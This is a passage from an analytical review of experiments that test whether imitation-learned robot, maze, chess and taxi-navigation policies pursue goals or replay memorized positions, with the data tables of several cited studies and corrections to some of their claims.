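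Other trials removed or replaced the object. When the salad dressing was gone, the arm still moved to where the dressing usually stood and closed its gripper on nothing. When a can of alphabet soup was in that spot, the arm grasped the soup. When the researchers replaced the instruction with a string of random letters, the arm made almost the same movement and picked up the salad dressing. The models also failed to combine tasks they could do separately. For example, one model could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but failed when instructed to do both.

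It may be wrong to call any of this a mistake, because in many of these tasks the training data never separated the object from its position. In LIBERO-Object, the group of tasks that includes the salad dressing, the demonstrations for each task keep the requested object in one fixed place. "Go to the salad dressing" and "go to this spot" fit such demonstrations equally well, just as the apple and its cell did in the grid. The standard test can't distinguish the two goals either. In a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Allada, Bhatia and colleagues examined the starting positions supplied with LIBERO-Object and found that they cover less than the 5 by 5 centimeter square the task definitions allow for the target. An arm that always goes to one point can pass a task if its grip tolerates the distance from that point to the target's farthest starting position.

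How to interpret the random-letter test also depends on whether the policy needed the instruction during training. In three of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, the arrangement of objects is usually enough to identify the task, so a policy could ignore the instruction throughout training without performing worse. In the fourth group, LIBERO-Goal, all ten tasks share one scene, so a policy has to use the instruction to know which task to do.

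Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models rely on "rote memorization of action sequences and environment layouts". The results show that the object's current position had little effect on where the arm reached. It is harder to tell whether the arm was replaying a sequence of movements. The scene was otherwise nearly unchanged and the arm had no maze to navigate, so a recorded motion would look much the same as a fresh movement toward the old spot. The removed-object trial has the same problem, since either kind of policy would close its gripper on empty space.

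### Replaying a motion or choosing the wrong object

In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate the two. They tested pi0.5 and GR00T-N1.7, another vision-language-action model, after correcting how the LIBERO-PRO software passes instructions to the model. On LIBERO-Goal, pi0.5 succeeded in 34 percent of trials with swapped objects, close to the 38 percent that Zhou and colleagues reported.

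When the researchers swapped the requested object with another one, pi0.5 often went to the requested object's original position and took the other object. When they shifted the requested object by 10 centimeters, the arm followed it. In nine further trials they did both, so the wrong object was slightly away from the requested object's original position. The arm adjusted to the wrong object's actual position in all nine.

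A policy that replayed fixed movements would have missed. Pi0.5 seems to move to a roughly memorized location and then use the camera to correct the last part of the movement. This is more capable pattern matching than a stored list of actions, and it explains how a policy can handle small shifts without using the identity of the object it should fetch. The result was the same in all nine trials, though that is a small number.

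The same researchers labeled what pi0.5 did in 381 trials with changed objects or instructions. It carried out the original task in 52 percent of them and another task from its training in 15 percent. Only 4 percent ended in movements with no recognizable aim. Because the arm usually did something competent and familiar, a success score alone gives a poor picture of what went wrong.

Tests are much less informative when the old movement is still correct. Within each group of tasks, both models did better on every test that reworded the instructions or altered the objects than on any test that required a different action. A memorizer would show that pattern, but so would many other policies.

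### Where six newer policies went

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, ran the moved-goal test on six models and recorded where each arm first closed its gripper. All six succeed on 85 to 98 percent of the standard LIBERO tasks. In one experiment, the researchers swapped the requested object with another and kept the instruction. In the other, they left the objects in place and requested a different one. The table gives the number of attempts in which the gripper first closed at each place.

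| Model | Attempts per test | Swapped: on the requested object | Swapped: at its old place | New request: at the usual object for that scene | New request: where the requested object was in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 0 | 200 | 167 | 30 |
| pi0-FAST | 200 | 0 | 199 | 3 | 191 |
| pi0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 197 |
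| pi0.5 | 200 | 42 | 121 | 36 | 157 |

After the swap, five of the models went to the old place in 796 of 800 attempts and never to the object. Although they behaved almost identically in this test, the new requests show that they had learned different things. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA in effect chose a place based on the scene, mostly doing what they had always done there whatever the instruction was. The three pi models responded to the instruction, but in effect chose a place based on the object's name, going to where the newly requested object had been in its own demonstrations even though it was now elsewhere in the scene.

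Pi0.5's count of 42 successful reaches needs a correction like the one for invisible coins. In two of the five tasks, the swap put the requested object in a place where the arm had learned to go for other objects, so it might have gone there without looking for the requested one. Leaving those tasks out reduces the count to 29 of 200. The other five models had no successful reaches with or without those tasks.

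Recording the destination also helps distinguish between failures that all count as a zero success rate. SmolVLA never succeeded with moved objects in LIBERO-Object or LIBERO-Spatial. Its gripper never closed on the requested object first in LIBERO-Object, but it did so in 89 percent of attempts in LIBERO-Spatial, where SmolVLA failed later in the task.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, ran a smaller test of pi0.5 on different simulated tasks, in which the arm puts a named fruit on a plate. After they swapped the positions of the fruit and another object, the arm grasped the fruit in 3 of 18 attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 41 percent, which is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' result. But the two studies got different results when the instruction changed. When Bhardwaj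 and colleagues named a different fruit, the arm reached for the original one in all ten attempts. Each team used a version of pi0.5 further trained on its own set of tasks, and that training may determine whether the model looks up a location by the scene or by the object's name.

### How far the goal moves

Distance has a large effect. Zhang and colleagues moved three objects in LIBERO-Goal to empty positions and measured how often the gripper first closed on the object:

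| Model | Less than 20 cm | 20 to 30 cm | More than 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| pi0.5 | 100% | 55% | 24% |
| pi0-FAST | 80% | 50% | 3% |
| pi0 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5% | 3% | 0% |

An experimenter who had moved the objects by only 10 or 15 centimeters might have concluded that pi0.5 goes wherever the object is. The decline at larger distances fits a policy that recalls a place and corrects its aim when it sees something nearby. A policy that locates the object and plans a reach to it shouldn't show this decline, unless the more distant positions are also harder for the arm to reach.

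The researchers developed an adjustment to pi0.5's movements that raised its rate for the most distant objects from 24 to 50 percent. When they replaced part of this adjustment with a push in the object's true direction, the rate rose to 81 percent. The arm could therefore reach most of these positions, but pi0.5 did not steer it toward them strongly enough.

### Two routes inside one network

Pi0.5 sometimes goes to the moved object but more often goes to the old place. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues measured attention, which is how heavily one part of the network draws on information from another. In pi0.5, the part that processes the object's name gave the image patches showing the moved object 6.4 times the average weight. In pi0, those patches got no more than about the average. So pi0.5's network had located the moved object, even though the arm usually went to the old place.

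The instruction can affect the movement directly or through the parts of the network that process the image, which combine the object's name with what the camera shows. The researchers blocked one route at a time, without changing the image or the instruction, and repeated the swap test. Pi0.5 reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts with neither route blocked, and in none with the image route blocked. When the direct route was blocked, it reached the moved object in 64 attempts and returned to the old place about half as often as with neither route blocked.

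Without the direct route, the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts in the original scenes. Both routes lead to the same place there, so nothing in training would have removed either one. They conflicted only when the object moved, and the arm then usually followed the direct route.

A failed moved-goal test doesn't by itself show that a network learned only positions, since pi0.5 returned to the old place 121 times despite having learned about objects too. pi0 may have learned only positions, because blocking either route produced no clear reaches to the moved object. The two models fail in a similar way, and their behavior in the swap test doesn't explain why.

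As in Test A, a policy that reached the moved object every time could still be following a cue rule, such as "move the gripper toward the thing with this name".

### When training moves the goal

If fixed positions in the demonstrations are the cause, demonstrations with varied positions should help. *Is OpenVLA Truly Robust?* (Pang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where training on two positions was not enough. OpenVLA succeeded only when the object was at one of the two target positions from training, and even then at most half the time, because it picked one of the two at random and reached for it without using the camera to find the object.

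One possible reason is that the cloning loss only slightly favors a policy that uses the object's position. Suppose the expert goes to each position equally often, and a demonstration has 100 steps. A policy that ignores the object gives the correct direction a probability of 0.5 at the step where the two routes divide, which adds 0.69 to the loss at that step. After that, the arm's position indicates the route, so the policy can copy the expert perfectly. Averaged over the demonstration, ignoring the object raises the loss by about 0.007 per step.

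Chen and colleagues tested the effect of variety on a real robot arm. They trained one policy on 400 demonstrations with the objects always in the same layout, and another on 400 demonstrations spread over four layouts in which the same instruction required different reaches. The results were:

| Training | Familiar positions | New positions | New objects at new positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layout | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 0 of 10 |
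| Four layouts | 37 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 8 of 10 |

The number of demonstrations was the same, so the improvement must come from their variety. A third policy, trained on matching demonstrations from different layouts at the same time, succeeded 35 out of 40 times at new positions. In the same team's simulations, more demonstrations of the usual kind did not make up for a lack of variety. Increasing the training data from a quarter of the original LIBERO demonstrations to all of them still left success with swapped objects at least 34 percentage points below the standard score.

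Varied demonstrations help only if the learner can distinguish the scenes. The team also made extra demonstrations by mirroring the simulated scenes and the arm's movements. Mirroring some scenes from front to back changed the correct reach but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the standard tasks fell from 94 to 24 percent because the policy was learning two different movements for scenes it could hardly tell apart. Mirroring from left to right, or shifting the objects as well, solved the problem.

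The policy trained on four layouts has clearly learned more than to reach for one fixed place. It may have learned to locate the object and go to it, or it may be interpolating between the reaches it has seen. Placing the object well outside the range of the training layouts would distinguish these explanations better than placing it between them, as long as the arm can reach it.

The extra demonstrations also helped only with the part of the task they varied. The mirrored demonstrations for LIBERO-Spatial moved the bowl's destination, but every instruction still asked for the bowl. When Chen and colleagues requested a new destination, the policy trained without these demonstrations put the bowl in the original place in 29 of 30 attempts, while the policy trained with them did so in only 3. When they requested a different object, both policies still picked up the bowl.

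## Changing the layout

An experimenter leaves the goal where it was and changes what lies between it and the learner, such as the walls. A learner that plans toward the goal should find a new route, while one that recalls its old movements should repeat them. György Gergely, Zoltán Nádasdy and colleagues (1995) ran a test of this kind with infants in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*.

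The infants watched an animation in which a small circle jumped over a block to reach a larger circle. Once they had lost interest, the experimenters removed the block. The small circle then either made the same jump or went straight to the large circle. The infants looked longer at the jump, even though the straight path was the new movement. A control group that had first watched the same jump with the block out of the way did not look longer at the jump. The infants in the main group therefore seem to have expected the circle to take the direct path once nothing was in its way.

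### Adding a wall and taking one away

The same test works on an imitator. Suppose every demonstration in the apple grid includes the wall from Test B, so the expert at (3,3) goes up, right, right and down to reach the apple. When the wall is removed, a memorizer still takes those four steps, while a planner reaches the apple in two.

The cue rule that failed Test B looks intelligent when a wall disappears, but it could not have copied the demonstrations just described. A slightly better rule is to step toward the apple and go up if something is in the way. This rule copies the detour and also takes the direct path once the wall is gone, without any planning.

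To expose that rule, the experimenter needs a layout in which the best route first leads away from the apple. For example, the agent could start in a pocket with walls above it, below it and on the apple's side. An agent following the rule would stay stuck in the pocket, while a planner would back out and go around the walls.

Moving a wall that doesn't affect the best route is also a useful check. If the learner fails there too, the scene's new appearance is probably the cause, and its failures in other layouts are weak evidence about whether it can plan.

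### Cloned policies in new mazes

Gavenski and Rodrigues built Labyrinth, a collection of small mazes, to run layout tests on imitation learners. In the main experiment, the mazes are five cells by five, and the agent always starts in the lower left corner and must reach the upper right. The experiment uses 100 mazes each for training, validation and the final test, and no maze appears twice. The demonstrations follow shortest routes. At each step the learner gets a picture of the whole maze, so it has all the information it needs to find the way.

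The table gives the percentage of mazes in which behavioral cloning reached the goal. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Cloned policy | Training mazes | Validation mazes | Test mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1,000 epochs | 37% | 6% | 2% |
| Trained for 10,000 epochs | 100% | 41% | 34% |
| With a stronger image encoder | 100% | 56% | 53% |

Five other imitation methods, trained like the original clone, solved between 0 and 5 percent of the test mazes.

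A policy that had memorized the demonstrations would have solved all the training mazes, so the original clone's drop from 37 percent to 2 percent in new mazes doesn't show memorization. The clone had learned neither the training mazes nor how to navigate, so its score in new mazes is weak evidence of which it would have learned with better training.

Gavenski and Rodrigues conclude that the improved clones learned to pick out the features that indicate the correct action, but not how to navigate. They point out that a better image encoder raised the scores without closing the gap between training and test.

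That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The demonstrations were the same for all three clones, so the rise from 2 to 53 percent shows that much of the original failure came from too little training and difficulty reading the picture. The network received each maze as an image 64 pixels wide, which leaves at most 13 pixels for a cell and fewer for a wall. We don't know how much of the remaining gap has the same causes.

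The success score also magnifies small errors. A route from corner to corner takes at least eight steps, and one mistake can ruin it, because a policy without memory or randomness that walks into a wall will keep walking into it. If every error caused failure and errors were equally likely at each of eight steps, a success rate of 53 percent would mean the policy chose correctly about 92 percent of the time, and the original clone's 2 percent would mean it did so about 61 percent of the time.

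On the other hand, the clone may be less capable than its 53 percent suggests. The start and goal are always in the same two corners, so most of the correct actions are "up" and "right". A policy that takes whichever of these is open will solve some mazes it has never seen. For instance, in 170 of the 192 possible three-by-three mazes without loops, the only route between those corners consists entirely of up and right steps. The share must be lower in larger mazes, but the paper reports no score for such a policy, so it is hard to know how impressive 53 percent is.

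The results from four-by-four mazes suggest that such habits matter. Behavioral cloning and three of the other methods each scored between 33 and 37 percent on the training, validation and test mazes. They should have done better on the training mazes if they had memorized them, and it would be odd for four different methods to stop at the same low level if they had learned to navigate. A shared habit that happens to solve about a third of the mazes would explain both results. When the researchers moved the start and the goal, the same four methods fell to between 3 and 6 percent.

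The original clone shows a similar weakness in five-by-five mazes. It succeeded 40 percent of the time from new starting cells and never when both the start and the goal were new. Repeating that trial with the improved clone would be a good next step. If the clone navigates, its success rate should drop little, but if it depends on going up and right, it should fail in most mazes. Labyrinth can also compute the best action for every cell, so an experimenter could score the clone separately on cells where the best step is down or left.

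For each new image, Gavenski and Rodrigues also looked for the training images that the cloned networks represented as most similar. These often showed the agent elsewhere in a maze but with similar walls around it. Matching images this way resembles the similarity measure that got a learner around the wall in Test B without any goal. The improved clone may be solving mazes partly in this way, although the images a network represents as similar don't fully determine how it chooses an action.

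### A chess policy on unfamiliar boards

Chess allows the same kind of test on a much larger scale, because the experimenter can rearrange the pieces and keep checkmate as the goal. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to imitate the chess engine Stockfish, which searches through possible continuations, but to choose their own moves without searching. The resulting policy reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess.

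Strong play in ordinary games could come from an amortized planner or from interpolation between millions of similar positions. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested this on unfamiliar boards in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They trained a transformer by behavioral cloning on 525 million positions from Lichess games, each labeled with the move Stockfish rated best. The model receives only the current position and can output illegal moves.

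Before training the chess model, the researchers removed about 2.5 million positions in which a player had more pieces of some type than the game starts with, such as a third queen, or two bishops on squares of the same color. These positions arise only when a pawn reaches the far end of the board and becomes another piece. The researchers then tested the model on similar positions and on the starting positions of Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns. They also made artificial boards with up to fifteen white knights and four white rooks.

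| Boards | Legal move | Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Unfamiliar puzzles | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Two bishops on the same color | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The model clearly learned how the pieces move. It made only four illegal moves on the unfamiliar puzzles, all involving a pinned piece, which cannot move without exposing its own king. Since 342 of the puzzles contained a pinned piece, the model usually handled pins correctly. A planner needs this knowledge of the rules, but a policy can have it without pursuing checkmate, so we can't determine from the legal-move rates whether the model has a goal.

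The rates for Stockfish's first choice are more relevant but harder to compare. A puzzle usually has one good move, while a starting position has several, and the model can choose a good one that Stockfish ranked second. The fairest comparison is between the two sets of puzzles. The model's rate fell by less than three percentage points, and its rate of solving a whole puzzle, which usually takes several moves, fell from 58.8 to 54.7 percent. The extra queen had little effect on the model's tactics, but many tactics that work with two queens also work with one, so a policy that interpolates well could pass this test too.

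The model's first moves in Chess960 show more clearly that it carried over openings from ordinary chess, even though the pieces behind the pawns had changed. In 695 of the 959 new starting positions, it advanced the c-pawn or d-pawn two squares, both standard first moves in ordinary chess. Stockfish did so in only 267.

The learner must have adjusted some of its moves to the new arrangement of the pieces, because it matched Stockfish in 23 percent of the positions. If it had chosen moves with the same frequencies but without regard to the arrangement, it would have matched in about 12 percent.

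### From single moves to whole games

Mészáros and colleagues then entered the model in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, set to levels 0 to 4 out of 20, and also let it play on Lichess. Each player played 500 games in each tournament. The third game in the table, Horde, is a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no other pieces. Ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde, so the model's opponents in that game were versions of Fairy-Stockfish, a related program.

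| Game | Place among six | Share of points | Lichess rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 3rd | 61% | 1550 |
| Chess960 | 5th | 36% | 1571 |
| Horde | 6th | 15% | 1178 |

The model does clearly worse at Chess960 in the tournament, but its Lichess rating is no lower. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the opponents. Stockfish searches for good moves the same way in standard chess and Chess960, but people rely on familiar patterns and memorized openings, which help them less in Chess960. If the model and its human opponents both get worse, the model's rating can stay the same.

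The opponents on Lichess also differed between the two games. People made up 14 percent of them in standard chess and 57 percent in Chess960, and the rest were programs. Their average rating was 1572 in standard chess and 2041 in Chess960. The tournament is therefore better evidence of how much the shuffled pieces affected the model's play.

In the tournament, Stockfish played the first ten moves for each side of every Chess960 game at full strength, and the standard games began from established openings. The model took over from there and still did worse in positions that came from shuffled starts, so unfamiliar opening moves alone can't explain the loss. The decline is equally consistent with an amortized planner and a policy that interpolates.

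### Why captures can look like a new plan

Horde's starting board looks nothing like that of ordinary chess, which seems to make it the strictest test, but Horde also changes Black's goal. White has no king, so Black, with its usual pieces, wins by capturing every white piece, a goal the model never encountered in training. White still wins by checkmating the black king, but with very different material.

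The model's input does not specify the new goal, although the white king is missing. The researchers still observe that, as Black, the model plays as though capturing pieces is an advantage. It was not trained on Horde, so this tendency must come from ordinary chess, where taking an undefended piece usually makes it easier to win and Stockfish recommends many such captures. A policy that copies those moves will keep capturing in Horde, where each capture also happens to bring Black closer to winning. The captures would therefore look the same whether the model was copying Stockfish or had inferred the new objective.

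The text of the 2025 paper overstates the model's wins as Black, which makes the adaptation look stronger than it was. It reports 31 wins in 250 games as White and 76 in 250 as Black. But according to the results table, the model's opponents won 205 of the 250 games it played as Black and there were no draws, so the model won only 45. The 76 is evidently the total for both colors, since 31 and 45 add up to 76, and 76 wins in 500 games matches the model's 15 percent share of the points.

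A revised version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning is titled *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*. Its abstract gives no Horde win count and makes weaker claims about strategy than the original. It describes the model's rule-following as robust and its strategic reasoning as more limited.

With the corrected count, the model won 18 percent of its games as Black and 12 percent as White. The difference still favors the new goal, but Black also won 61 percent of the games that the five engines played among themselves. This general advantage for Black could entirely explain the model's better results on that side. Its poor results as White may be a capability failure, meaning that it couldn't play competently toward any goal with 36 pawns.

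A better test would use Horde positions in which Black has a quiet move that wins and a tempting capture that loses, perhaps because it lets a white pawn become a queen. A model that had merely kept its preference for captures would choose the capture.

### Taxi rides with forced detours

An experimenter can also force a learner off its route without changing the map. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, using transformers trained on taxi rides in Manhattan. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns, such as north or southwest. The training data included no map, so the model had to infer the taxi's position from the turns so far.

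The pickup and drop-off points came from real rides, but programs generated the routes. One model learned from shortest paths, another from paths that were shortest after a random change to the length of each street, and a third from random walks through the city. In the detour test, the experimenters replaced some of the model's turns with other legal ones and checked whether it still completed a valid route. The columns give the probability of a detour at each turn:

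| Trained on | None | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with altered lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

Without detours, the shortest-path model found the true shortest route for 97 percent of new pairs of origin and destination. When each turn had a 1 percent chance of being a forced detour, the share of valid rides fell by 30 percentage points. The model's training routes averaged about 38 turns, and roughly a third of rides that long would include a detour, so almost every ride with even one detour must have failed.

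The model trained on random walks handled detours much better. It completed almost every ride when half its turns could be replaced, and it still completed 51 percent when the experimenters chose its lowest-ranked legal turn three times out of four. MIT's news article about the study, *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, overstates the result when it reports that detours caused all the navigation models to fail.

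Vafa and colleagues attribute the failures to faulty internal maps. They also tried to reconstruct the street map implied by the routes the random-walk model generated, and the result contained streets with physically impossible directions.

The difference between the models may also come from how common detours were in their training data. A shortest path never contains a pointless turn, so after one detour the shortest-path model has to continue a sequence unlike any it was trained on. Random walks often contain such turns. Even a model with a good map might fail after an unfamiliar detour because it no longer tracks the taxi's position correctly.

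*Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) found signs of this problem in a language model trained to navigate. The researchers took 10,000 routes that the model had predicted correctly and altered one step in each. When they changed the road, only 12 percent of the model's next choices were roads it could actually take, compared with 44 percent when they changed the direction and 59 percent when they changed the distance. They suggest that the model had lost track of its position or didn't know which roads were available there.

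### A good map and a weak sense of position

Two years after the original taxi study, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's internal activity and found a much better map than its routes had suggested. They could read the taxi's current intersection from this activity. To test whether the model used this information, they changed the encoded position to an intersection next to the destination and checked whether the model's next turn would complete the trip from there. This worked in at least one ride for 99.3 percent of the intersections they could test.

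The network also represented the streets. When the researchers activated the pattern for one intersection and supplied a turn, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew more than any other in 77 percent of cases.

The model chooses between legal turns using an internal representation of the direction from the taxi to its destination, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. When they set the compass to a different direction, the taxi followed it. Disabling the compass left the turns legal, but the taxi had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

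A policy can recover from many detours in the detour test without planning a whole route if it knows the legal turns and favors those that point toward the destination. This is a more sophisticated cue rule, and it should work well in a city where many streets lead in roughly the right direction. The compass does show that the model uses the destination, unlike a list of remembered turns.

The failures came largely from the model losing track of its position. The model stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activity. Late in a long ride that is still far from its destination, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the pattern for another intersection can override it. The model then chooses a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. Strengthening the correct signal or removing the interference restored much of the model's performance.

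When Beckmann and colleagues forced turns with a probability of 75 percent, the model made an illegal move in 26 percent of rides. Individual forced turns did not disrupt the model's internal state more than its own turns did. But repeated forcing left the taxi still away from its destination late in a long ride, a situation that almost never occurred in training. An experimenter who counted only the illegal moves would conclude that the model's map was bad.

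They examined the random-walk model, so their explanation may not apply to the shortest-path model, which failed after a single detour. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) tried to make models trained on taxi routes more robust. It trained models on shortest paths to predict several future turns instead of just the next one, and added a constraint to keep their internal states consistent with the real continuation. These models succeeded more often when each turn had a 1 percent chance of a detour. The paper interprets the improvement as evidence of more coherent internal dynamics, but a model could also improve by keeping better track of its position.

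An experimenter can reduce this uncertainty through the choice of trips. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) selected its test pairs so that errors would be more likely to reflect an incoherent map than difficulty planning over long distances. An experimenter could also give the model its true position after every detour. If it then found a good route, its earlier failures would have come from losing track of its position.

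### A learned reward in a shifted maze

In the experiments so far, one network must both recognize the new layout and act in it. Fu, Luo and Levine (2018) separated these tasks in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's behavior from the learner's and extracts a reward function from the classifier. If that reward describes the expert's goal, it should remain useful after the layout changes.

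In one experiment, an agent had to get around a wall in a maze to reach a target. After the method learned a reward from demonstrations, the researchers moved the opening to the other side of the maze. They then used that reward to train a new policy in the changed maze.

The new policy performed almost as well as one trained on the true reward when its reward depended only on the agent's state, but did much worse when the reward could also depend on the action. A policy that another imitation method had learned in the original maze also transferred badly. One possible explanation for the difference between the two kinds of reward is that a reward for actions can favor particular moves in particular places. Such a reward may reflect the old route as much as the destination, so it becomes misleading when the route changes.

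This experiment tests whether the method recovered a reward that still applies when the old route no longer works. It doesn't show that the original policy could replan, because a new policy learned its route by trial and error in the changed maze. The Blocked Gridworld experiment described earlier is a more recent test of the same idea. As in Test B, success doesn't show whether the learned goal is the target or its location.

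A cloned policy has no separate reward that can be extracted and tested in another maze. If the clone fails after a wall moves, it may have learned the wrong goal, or it may have the right goal but be unable to find the new route. An experimenter can begin to distinguish these by training the clone further on routes to other targets in the changed maze, then testing it on the original target without demonstrating that route. If it now succeeds, it probably failed before partly because the new walls were unfamiliar.

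## Keeping the scene the same while the best action changes

A new maze or chess position changes both how the scene looks and which action is best, so a learner may fail only because the scene looks unfamiliar. An experimenter can reduce this problem by changing only one detail that alters the best action.

A deterministic policy gives the same action whenever its whole input is the same, and a policy that chooses at random gives the same action probabilities. The learner's input must therefore include whatever makes a different action best, such as a new instruction, a price on an object, an extra wall, or an event earlier in the trial. If an apple turns poisonous and nothing in the input indicates it, a perfect planner will walk to it just as a memorizer does.

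### Matched pairs

A matched pair consists of two situations that differ in a controlled way. They may look alike or different, and they may call for the same action or different ones, which gives four kinds of pair:

| | Best action is the same | Best action is different |
|---|---|---|
| **Scenes look alike** | Both accounts predict the same action in both scenes | An inverse planner switches; a pattern matcher repeats itself |
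| **Scenes look different** | An inverse planner repeats itself; a pattern matcher may switch | An inverse planner switches correctly; a pattern matcher may switch, but often to a wrong action |

The most useful pairs of scenes look alike but require different actions. Adding pairs that look different but require the same action helps show whether a learner is reacting to every change. The experimenter has to decide in advance what counts as looking alike.

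A policy that ignores the changed detail gives the same answer in both scenes of a pair. If that answer is right in one of them, the policy gets half the individual scenes right, which may look like partial understanding. It scores zero if the experimenter counts only pairs in which both answers are right. A policy that chooses at random with the same probabilities in both scenes will pass at most a quarter of the pairs.

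Robot policies seem to fail in both ways that the pattern-matching account predicts. The LIBERO-Gen benchmark, from *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), tests vision-language-action models on new combinations of familiar elements and in new domains. High-scoring models often behaved the same way when the meaning of the task changed, yet trivial changes to the environment disrupted them. The best model, pi0.5, scored 64.0 percent on new spatial combinations and 21.2 percent on new task combinations. The gap suggests that new tasks are harder for it than new arrangements, although the two sets of tests may also differ in difficulty.

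### The same scene with a different instruction

For a robot that takes written instructions, the easiest pair to build is one scene with two instructions. The experimenter resets the objects and the arm to the same starting state and changes only the words. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) does this with four robot policies, giving each the original instruction, one that names a different object, and a random sentence. A random sentence, like the random letters in LIBERO-PRO, has no correct action, so it can show whether the words affect the policy's actions but not whether the policy follows them.

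Some scenes allow only one instruction. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) counted how many of LIBERO's task instructions could validly replace the original in each scene. Each LIBERO-Goal scene allows nine other instructions and each LIBERO-Object scene allows five. LIBERO-Spatial allows none because its ten tasks all have the same goal.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, got around this limit by writing new instructions for the existing scenes. Their benchmark, LIBERO-CF, has 50 tasks that are possible in a LIBERO layout but that the training data rarely or never demonstrated there. Some ask for an object that was only part of the background in training. The researchers recorded whether the gripper touched the requested object and whether the robot completed the task. They also recorded the same two things for the task the robot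 had learned in that scene. The averages were:

| Model | Touched the requested object | Completed the new task | Touched the old task's object | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| pi0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| pi0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |

All three models completed the old task far more often than the new one. A success score alone would have recorded the failures on the new task without showing that the robots were completing the old one instead.

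Touching is a loose measure because a robot can touch both objects in one attempt. In the tasks with background objects, pi0 touched the requested object in 70.9 percent of attempts and the old one in 37.1 percent, so it must have touched both in some attempts. Zhang and colleagues, who also used LIBERO-CF, recorded where the gripper first closed, which allows only one result per attempt.

The robots had no demonstrations of the new tasks in these scenes, so they might have been unable to do them. To check, Fang and colleagues removed the old task's object from the scenes with background targets and gave the same new instructions. Average success rose from 20 to 40 percent, and pi0.5's rose from 24.4 to 54.4 percent, so pi0.5 could do many of the tasks it had been failing. Some of the improvement may have come from having one fewer wrong object in the scene, which would help even a policy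 that reached for objects at random.

### What happens when the instruction disappears

The same team also ran the standard LIBERO tasks without any instruction. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) did something similar, replacing every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". The table gives success rates for each group of tasks:

| Model and input | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
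|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, no instruction | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% |
| pi0.5, no instruction | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% |
| pi0.5, "do something" | 47.8% | 56.2% | 10.8% | 72.8% |

OpenVLA-OFT completed 98.2 percent of the LIBERO-Object tasks without an instruction, because the arrangement of objects was enough to identify the task. In LIBERO-Goal, the scene is the same for all ten tasks, and without an instruction the models succeeded about one time in ten, the same rate as a policy that always does the same task.

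The instruction still had some influence on pi0.5. Over 50 attempts with a new instruction, its grasps were spread around both the requested object and the old one, while with no instruction they were mostly around the old one. Fang and colleagues used this difference to strengthen the instruction's effect. At each step they computed the movement the policy would make with the instruction, $a_{\text{cond}}$, and the movement it would make from the image alone, $a_{\text{uncond}}$, and had the robot execute

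$$a = a_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{cond}} - a_{\text{uncond}})$$

The difference in brackets is the instruction's contribution, and a value of $\omega$ above one amplifies it. With a separately trained network predicting the movement from the image alone, pi0.5 touched the requested object in 46.3 percent of attempts, up from 30.8, and completed the new task in 21.7 percent, up from 13.2. OpenVLA-OFT improved only from 4.7 to 11.3 percent at touching the requested object, so the instruction may have contributed very little to its original movements.

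A new instruction may affect only later actions. In *Same Scene, Different Task*, Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) studied tasks such as picking up a yellow cube and placing it on a green plate. If the new instruction changes only the plate, the robot should still begin by picking up the yellow cube. A tester who compared only the first movements would wrongly conclude that the robot had ignored the change. Once the robot is holding the cube, comparing its next movements can show whether it responded to the new instruction.

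Yang and colleagues also trained models on such pairs, keeping a recorded image and changing the instruction to a combination that no demonstration contained. Three models then succeeded more often on new combinations. A fair test of models trained this way needs combinations that the training pairs didn't include either.

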